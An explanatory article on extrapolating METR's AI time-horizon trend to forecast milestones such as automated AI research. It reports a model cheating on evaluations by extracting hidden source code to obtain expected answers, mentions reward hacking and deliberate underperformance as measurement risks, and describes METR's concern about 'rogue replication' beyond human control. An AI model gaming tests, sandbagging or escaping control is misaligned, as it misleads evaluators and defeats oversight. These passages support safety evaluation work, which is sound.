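# Trend extrapolation in near-term forecasts of AI milestones, and where it stops being informative

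## Trend lines, task lengths and milestones in AI

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it beyond the last one. Forecasters apply it to measures of what AI systems can do to predict when AI will reach milestones. A milestone is a stated level of ability that AI either has or hasn't reached by a given date. The automation of AI research gets most of the attention, since AIs that do AI research might speed up later progress.

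Forecasters use trend lines in two ways. Some argue that a milestone cannot come before a certain date because the line will still be too low. Others predict that it will come when the line gets high enough. Both arguments depend on how well past measurements predict the coming months, which became a practical problem in 2026. By March, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for AI software engineering were much too conservative, and she no longer saw a solid trend that would rule out the automation of AI research that year.

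Ajeya Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and publishes the trend line that most of this debate is about. Such trend lines are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AIs. A single benchmark makes a poor trend line because scores start near zero and climb to the maximum, often within a few years, and 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on the next. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) complained that nobody had a good way to put GPT-2, from 2019, and o1, a much later model, on the same scale. They therefore measured tasks by how long they take people.

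### How METR measures a time horizon

METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the task.

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about thirty hours, such as finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) or writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the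 tasks as fast as they could. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates.

METR based its task lengths on the times of people who had never seen the code before. On a handful of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, but it may take someone who knows the project only a few minutes.

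METR then runs the AI model six times on each of the same tasks, using a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the AI gets a passing score without doing the task, and correct the scores.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

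p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever β is. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose an AI attempts five tasks ten times each, and each task is four times as long as the one before.

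| Human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 8 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1 | 8% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 64 minutes and β of about 0.86, which gives a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The AI solved the 16-minute task eight times out of ten, but the curve is fitted to all five results and crosses 80% at a slightly shorter task length. The made-up AI's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real AIs. Because the same AI can have such different horizons, a headline figure in hours should always include its success rate.

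Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

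The curve also assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty, so that going from 4 minutes to 16 counts the same as going from 4 hours to 16. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the assumption holds up fairly well. An AI that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore made much less progress than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The newest models have horizons far above 30 minutes, but GPT-4's was about 4 minutes in 2023. A trend line that starts there may be steep partly because horizons between 2 and 30 minutes can grow with little progress in ability.

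### The doubling time and its history

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic vertical axis where every doubling takes up the same height, so 1 hour is as far from 2 as 8 is from 16. If the points fall on a straight line, the horizon doubles at a fixed interval, called the doubling time. A horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every D months reaches H₀ × 2^(m/D) after m months. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into log₂ H₀ + m/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. A line that bends upward means superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

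Small differences in the doubling time D produce large differences in the forecast. In a year, a horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR's January 2026 figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours and 20 minutes. A year further along the trend from that point, the frontier horizon would be about 17, 43 or 54 hours, respectively.

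In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR used 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 to estimate that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Extending the trend line, they projected that models would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was a little over four months.

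Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the revision's doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one human work week. Most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates.

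| Published | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | original 170 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 228, with older results for the earliest models | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 228 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 228 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | recent leading models | enlarged again | about 3.6 months |

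The doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months cover different years and different tasks, so they are not enough to show a steady speed-up. The January release makes it possible to separate the two effects. On the old tasks, METR's doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 165 days since 2023. Switching to the new tasks, and a slightly different set of models, reduced the 165 days to 131. About half of the fall from seven months to four therefore comes from leaving out the early years, and the other half from changing the test. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

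Some of the speed-up looks real. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, against 196 for the whole period. But a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. These numbers fit a pace that increased around 2024 and has since stayed roughly steady better than one that keeps accelerating, but this conclusion is tentative because the test changed each time.

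Estimates of individual models' horizons are less stable than the estimated doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours and 50 minutes at the start of January, when AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's inventors, used it as an example. By the end of the month, the new tasks had raised the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes. METR then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

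*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human completion times behind the trend. METR averages only the successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts in the original data on tasks longer than a minute. Including the failures raised the AIs' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole line shifts up or down on the logarithmic chart and its slope stays the same.

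If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast is off by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month pace, whether it is for next year or for 2030. But the effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further the line is extended. ErnestScribbler named one bias that could change the line's slope and that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

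### A second yardstick

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, maintains a different measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks, but its scores have no everyday unit such as hours of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used four measures, including the ECI, and several showed a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) in 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose correctness is harder to check.

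### What counts as automating AI research

"The automation of AI research" can refer to several milestones, and a forecast date that is correct for one can be wrong by years for another.

Full automation of AI R&D means that AIs do all the ideation and implementation of AI research, with no humans needed. This is the strictest wording in common use. If AIs still need a person for even one kind of decision, such as which line of work to drop, they have not reached the milestone.

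The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones defined by what a company would choose. Its Automated Coder (AC) milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. This falls well short of automating AI research, because it concerns only programming, and people could still pick every research question and interpret every result. It also doesn't require AIs to be better at every part of programming, since a company might still prefer to keep tools that are poor at some jobs but very fast and cheap at the rest.

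The group's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone also covers the rest of the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A mixed team might still outperform both, so a company could reach SAR and have useful work for some of its human researchers for years. In theory, AIs could also do all the research without people and still fall short of SAR, because they do it worse than the best people would.

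Other forecasters choose different milestones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. The simplified version forecasts "near-full" automation of AI R&D, so some human work could remain.

None of these definitions specifies a task length in hours. To predict when any of these milestones will arrive using METR's chart, a forecaster also has to assume what time horizon the milestone requires. There is little reason to expect that horizon to be the same for an AI that replaces programmers and one that replaces the people who decide what to program.

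## How a trend line rules a milestone out

The argument that a milestone cannot come before a certain date, or rule-out argument, has four premises:

1. The measure now stands at H.
2. It doubles every D months and will go on doing so.
3. The milestone needs a level of at least T.
4. The gap between H and T is large compared with the error of the forecast.

Setting the trend's level after m months, H × 2^(m/D), equal to T and solving for m gives the wait:

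m = D × log₂(T/H)

Here log₂(T/H) is the number of doublings between today's level and the required one, and each doubling takes D months. If the premises hold, the milestone is at least m months away.

At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a forecaster believes that no AI could automate AI research unless it could complete tasks that take one working month (167 hours) half the time. That is 33.4 times the 2025 horizon, or 5.06 doublings. The horizon would reach 167 hours in late 2028 (after 35 months) if it doubles every seven months, or around August 2027 (after 20 months) if it doubles every four. At either rate, the forecaster can rule out 2026.

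One month is only a guess at the required level. The table shows how the wait changes with T, and includes METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time, 2.9 months for models since 2024.

| Required level T | Doublings from 5 hours | Wait if D = 7 months | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 2.9 months | Doubling time needed to arrive in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.0 | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months | 4.0 months |
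| One working month (167 hours) | 5.06 | 35 months | 20 months | 15 months | 2.4 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 61 months | 35 months | 25 months | 1.4 months |

### The speed a milestone would need

The last column comes from solving the same equation for D. To reach T in m months, the measure has to double every m / log₂(T/H) months. The argument is most useful in this form because it doesn't depend on knowing the true doubling time. A forecaster who trusts the seven-month trend and one who trusts the four-month trend disagree by 15 months about when AIs will do month-long tasks. But they agree that getting there by the end of 2026 would take a doubling every 2.4 months, which is faster than either expects. Anyone who predicts the milestone for that year has to explain why progress would be that fast.

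The required speed can also show that a rule-out is weak. If the trend puts a milestone 20 months away, reaching it within 12 months would take a doubling every 2.4 months, or 72 days. METR's fastest estimate was 89 days, so progress would only have to be about a quarter faster than that. The rule-out is much stronger for a forecaster who thinks the milestone needs year-long tasks, since those would take a doubling every 42 days.

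A forum user, tdko, made an informal argument of this kind in August 2025, when METR published GPT-5's results. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve published with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, passed 4 hours at the end of 2025. To reach 4 hours by then, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks, and tdko called the result strong evidence against the curve. One of the forecasters behind the curve replied that it was a simplified version of their model, and that the full model still had paths to superhuman coding in 2027 that GPT-5's results didn't strongly contradict.

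Forecasters can also check during the year whether progress is matching the required speed. A horizon that starts at 5 hours and reaches 167 a year later has to pass 12 hours by the end of March, 29 by the end of June and 70 by the end of September. In early 2026, according to later posts in tdko's thread, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, which fell to 12 when METR corrected its curve-fitting. That was fast enough for the March checkpoint, and in the same month Cotra gave up on ruling out automated AI research in 2026. By November progress had fallen behind the required pace, as the newest models had a horizon of about one working week and needed more than 100 hours. Ruling out month-long tasks in 2026 turned out to be right, but a forecaster looking at the trend line in March had little reason to be sure of it.

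### Objections to the premises

Estimates of the current level H can be badly wrong. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were discarded, and above 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. With a required level of 167 hours and a four-month doubling time, the wait would be 16 months under the first estimate, five months under the second and zero under the third.

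METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a sensible guess about one model, but it is partly circular as a defence of the rule-out argument, because a forecaster measures H to find out whether a new model has left the trend.

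A more general defence is that even a large error in H moves the date by only a few doubling times. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AIs would still be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months if each takes seven months. That is tolerable in a forecast for the next decade but too large for one about the next year.

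The doubling time can also change, for instance because of an algorithmic breakthrough. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in automating software engineering come about once every ten years, and that the existing trend already includes some substantial advances. That rate implies roughly a 10% chance in any given year. Even if Greenblatt is right, then, a forecaster can't be much more than 90% confident in ruling out a milestone within a year, unless most such breakthroughs would be too small, or take too long to exploit, to bring the milestone that soon.

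The required level T is the hardest number to defend, since nobody has seen an AI automate AI research. Perhaps AIs could do it with much shorter tasks, by splitting a project into pieces and passing notes from one piece to the next. A defender of a high T can reply that somebody has to manage the whole project, and that managing a month-long project is a month-long task. The forecaster can also choose a lower T to be safe. Each halving of T brings the date forward by only one doubling time, but several halvings can change the conclusion. If a working week is enough, the trend with a four-month doubling time reaches T in exactly 12 months and no longer rules out the milestone within the year.

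The gap must also be large compared with the forecast error. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true horizon was at the top of that range, about 12 hours, it was only 3.8 doublings short of a working month, and the fastest trend would cover them in 11 months. That would happen only if the forecast had both underestimated the horizon and overestimated the doubling time. A forecaster can allow for both errors by starting from a high H and a short D and checking whether T is still out of reach.

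### Why a crude measure can exclude a date but not predict one

A trend line can rule out a milestone for as long as it stays below a level that the milestone requires. Predicting that the milestone will arrive takes a level that guarantees it. For example, a learner who can't steer around an empty car park isn't ready to drive a taxi, but being able to do so doesn't show that a learner is ready.

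Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and AIs do better on them than in messier settings. METR observed that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) could solve many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes another test, in which an agent worked on real software tasks. Its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review.

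A trend line can still rule a milestone out when its measure overstates what AIs can do. If an AI can't do month-long tasks under tidy test conditions, it almost certainly can't do a month of research in a company. The same overstatement makes a prediction of arrival unreliable, because an AI whose horizon passes 167 hours on tidy tasks may still fail at messy ones. Greenblatt guessed that AIs' horizons on engineering work inside AI companies were about half as long as on METR's tasks. If so, the wait is one doubling time longer than the formula gives, which makes the rule-out safer.

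This reasoning works only if the measure overstates the AI's ability. Broken tasks, a poor scaffold or an AI that deliberately underperforms would make the measured horizon too short, so a date that looks ruled out might not be. Greenblatt also mentions that an AI company could train a model on its own code and research tasks, and the model might then do better at the company's work than its other results suggest.

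### METR's safety arguments about future models

METR used rule-out arguments in 2025 to judge the danger of models that didn't exist yet. AI companies can use a powerful model internally before they release it, so an evaluator who tests only finished models may be too late. One danger METR considered was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off very rapid progress. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires and defends the resources it needs to run without human control.

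METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered both the model and "incremental development" beyond it, defined as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. METR judged that such development was unlikely to lead to either danger. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes (95% interval 1 to 4.5 hours), up from 1 hour and 32 minutes for o3. That step was a little over half a doubling, and another of the same size would end at about 3 hours and 25 minutes. The conclusion is easy to accept, but it applies only to a small improvement. METR later remarked that such a definition risks circularity, since it assumes a small improvement instead of forecasting one, and said it would use calendar time or computing power in future.

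It did so in November 2025, in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next coding model, which covered the following six months. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, between what the seven-month and four-month trends would have given. METR then worked out how far OpenAI's models could plausibly get:

- It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
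- It moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model before the release.
- For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one sample in 40 exceeded.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable extrapolations gave somewhat different results, so METR rounded up to a bound of 20 hours. To pass 20 hours within six months, the horizon would have had to double about every two months, or every 2.8 months if OpenAI had a two-month head start.

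METR then had to show that a 20-hour horizon was not enough. An AI with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already failed all five attempts at that project and all five at a text-based adventure game. The 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so AIs would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

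Speeding up researchers tenfold would take much more than this, because AIs would have to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. METR argued that, at least in some areas, checking, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail takes more than 10% of the time it would have taken to write the code. An engineer who still has to do this can't become ten times as fast, however quickly the AI writes.

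In reaching this conclusion, METR assumed that there would be no exceptional breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power, though it wrote that it could not rule out either. It also relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities, that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI gave METR confidential information that supported the 20-hour bound. METR had not verified OpenAI's statements, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

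METR checked whether it had underestimated the model. Dropping seven flawed tasks and counting cheating as success raised the estimated horizon to 5 hours and 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this was still far from concerning. The middle of the range supports that, but a model at the top would have passed 20 hours in about a month if horizons doubled every four months. To estimate the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR also combined the best result that any AI had achieved on each task. This gave about 10 hours, or 15.5 without the flawed tasks, so METR had not shown that its tasks could detect a model at the 20-hour bound.

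METR has kept using this kind of argument. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November lists extrapolation among the evidence for METR's planned assessments of the whole AI industry, along with tests of the most advanced models, real-world impacts and information from the companies.

### Greenblatt's case against "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer in all the ways a person can, and can work on complex tasks for days or weeks like a highly capable employee. Greenblatt gave this forecast a probability of about 6%.

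He first made the description testable. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do all or virtually all AI R&D without human help, and do the same for most scientific work and white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AIs obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would be wrong.

Anthropic had not published intermediate forecasts for 2026, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and worked backwards, using the sequence of events in *AI 2027* compressed to about 60% of its length.

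| Date | Engineering tasks AIs complete more often than not | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.5 hours | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | one day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5 times |
| December 2026 | AIs do all or nearly all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AIs do all or nearly all AI R&D | |

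To match the timeline, the time horizon would have to double about every two months to go from 1.5 hours to a working day by March, then more than once a month to reach two weeks by June. Greenblatt's extension of METR's trend reached only 16 hours at the end of 2026, or 3 hours at an 80% success rate. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026.

Greenblatt then considered reasons why progress might beat the trend. AIs might speed up AI research well before they automate it, but he argued that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. The trend might also bend upward and become superexponential. But for AIs to automate research engineering by the end of 2026, that change would have had to be nearly complete within the next two doublings, and he saw no reason to expect it during that period in particular.

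Greenblatt had more sympathy for doubts about the whole method. AIs had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on their own to being fairly good at it in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it. People had been using the time-horizon trend to make predictions for only a short time, and they may have singled it out because it happened to look smooth. These doubts made Greenblatt less certain, and he gave about a 15% chance that AIs would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

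Greenblatt's last argument is that a level of ability can be necessary for powerful AI without being sufficient. One could extend METR's trend until AIs reliably do tasks of several months, assume that they can then automate engineering, and expect powerful AI soon afterwards. Greenblatt thought this would give too early a date, and used it only as a loose lower bound on the wait. METR's tasks are easier than a company's real work, and its comparison group is good engineers rather than the best. Some skills that full automation needs may also be unusually hard to train. After automating engineering, AIs would still have to master the rest of AI research and then other fields, which he thought could take another one to four years. Even if AIs had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%.

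Greenblatt's extrapolation was too low, and he has since revised his forecasts. He had extrapolated a horizon of 16 hours for the end of 2026, but the newest models had already reached about 40 hours in November. The error was too small to overturn his rule-out. Three-month tasks (about 500 hours) are five doublings from 16 hours and 3.6 from 40, so even if the horizon doubled every month from November, it would not reach them until late February 2027. On his argument, powerful AI would still be some way off at that point.

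## How a trend line is turned into an arrival date

To predict when a milestone will arrive, a forecaster can keep the formula for the wait, m = D × log₂(T/H), but T now has to be a sufficient level instead of a necessary one. This leaves no safe choice of T, because one that is too low gives too early a date and one that is too high gives too late a date. Forecasters therefore put a probability distribution over T. The chance that the milestone has arrived after m months is the chance that T is no higher than the trend at that point:

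P(arrived by month m) = P(T ≤ H × 2^(m/D))

Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. A forecaster's median for T, the horizon the milestone requires, is one working year (2,000 hours), with a 10% chance that one working month is enough and a 10% chance that even 12 working years is too little. The trend reaches one working month after 30 months, one working year after 44 and 12 working years after 58, so the forecaster should give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived by those dates. The low and high values of T differ by a factor of 144, but the corresponding dates are only about two and a half years apart because each doubling of T adds four months. Uncertainty about the doubling time would widen the range of dates.

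Real forecasters have been even less sure of T. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives two estimates of the 80% horizon needed for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stricter milestone than Automated Coder (AC). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic gave a median of six weeks, with an interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. The medians are 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months at the forecast's 4.5-month doubling time. The 10-year figure is so high partly because it refers to METR's tasks and METR's way of timing people. The corresponding estimate for real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives, was six months.

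### Projecting the horizon alone

Some projections omit T and give only the measure's future value. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made such a projection from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They treated each model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that had no benchmark in common. Epoch AI uses this method for its capabilities index. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

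Ability on this scale closely tracked the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon (R² = 0.85), so Ho and colleagues could convert one into the other:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

Extending the ability trend by three years gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Seventeen weeks is 680 hours at 40 hours a week, or 2,856 hours around the clock. The formula gives about 1,900 hours at the projected ability of 4.4, which matches neither conversion.

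Ho and colleagues called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The same method applied in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. To judge whether AIs with a 17-week horizon can replace programmers, someone still has to choose T, the horizon that would be long enough, even if the forecast of 17 weeks is accurate.

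### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, starts from METR's trend in 80% time horizons. Each forecaster estimates the present doubling time and how much faster or slower later doublings will be, then guesses the horizon that would be enough for an automated coder (AC). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, chose a horizon of three years. Eli Lifland guessed about 130 years, which requires 5.4 more doublings, or another two and a half years if each doubling takes 5.5 months.

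The model then converts the required horizon into effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. It is the compute needed to train an equally good AI with the methods of a fixed reference date. If a company trains with four times as much compute and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

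Expressing the trend in terms of effective compute lets the forecast date change when compute growth changes. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the time horizon doubles every four months. Each tenfold increase then brings three doublings. Going from one hour to one working year takes 11 doublings, or roughly a 4,500-fold increase in effective compute. At tenfold a year, that is 3.7 years away. If growth slows to fivefold a year because chips or money run short, the same horizon is 5.2 years away. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model that ties the horizon's growth rate directly to that of compute. In that model, a slowdown could delay a one-month 80% horizon by seven years.

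Some forecasters prefer to keep calendar time on the axis. They note that computer chips improved at a steady yearly rate for decades while investment in them changed a lot, perhaps because the forces speeding progress up and slowing it down roughly cancelled. The argument for plotting progress against investment instead is that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, as nearly everyone accepts, a moderate slowdown in investment should also slow progress.

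Once the target is set, the model simulates the leading company's research. Programmers, AIs and computing power make the company's methods more efficient, though each gain is harder than the last. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The modellers fit this curve to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and to the effective compute required for AC. More automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute sooner. AC arrives when effective compute passes the required level.

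One run of the simulation gives one date. To get a distribution, the forecasters give a range for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and records the resulting date. They then adjust the result by judgement. In December Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the simulations' median, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model and thought it had turned out well.

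Comparing that previous model, published with *AI 2027*, with the new one shows how much the arrival date depends on the equations. With median inputs, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. Revised inputs, mainly for the time horizon, account for about one year of the five-year difference. In the new model, AI also speeds up research less before it automates coding, which adds about two years. The old model's estimate of this speedup ignored diminishing returns and also contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and including the compute that experiments need adds about another. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

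### The revision of April 2026

Three months later, revised inputs moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland shortened his doubling time estimate to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

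A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. The table assumes a current 80% horizon of one hour, a working year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from one hour | Wait at 5.5 months each | Wait at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 12.6 | 69 months | 50 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |

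Together the changes shorten the wait by 25 months. If the doubling time changes first, it removes 19 months and the lower requirement removes another 6. In the other order, the lower requirement removes 9 months and the doubling time removes 16. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because his settings make later doublings faster. His original wait was therefore shorter than 69 months, and the stretch from one year to three took up little of it.

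The evidence for the faster doubling time was much better than the evidence for the lower requirement. The faster doubling time rested on METR's revised task suite and on results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. For the lower requirement, the AI Futures Project cited only "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". A strong new model can bring the forecast date forward in three ways, by raising H, shortening D and leading the forecaster to lower T. Forecasters who make all three adjustments because of the same model should check that they aren't counting the same surprise more than once.

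### Whether any horizon is enough

Nobody can yet check whether one year, three years or 130 years is the right requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed this among the "huge weaknesses" of their method, writing that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does.

An AI with a finite horizon might not be enough to replace a company's programmers. An employer would naturally take a three-year horizon to mean that the company does better with the AI on projects much shorter than three years and with a person on much longer ones. On that reading, an AI with any finite horizon would still do worse than people on long enough projects. If some of a company's work is that long, the company keeps its programmers until the horizon is infinite, which never happens on a trend line with a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo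 and his colleagues expect AIs to beat people on projects of every length eventually, which is their main reason for bending the line upwards.

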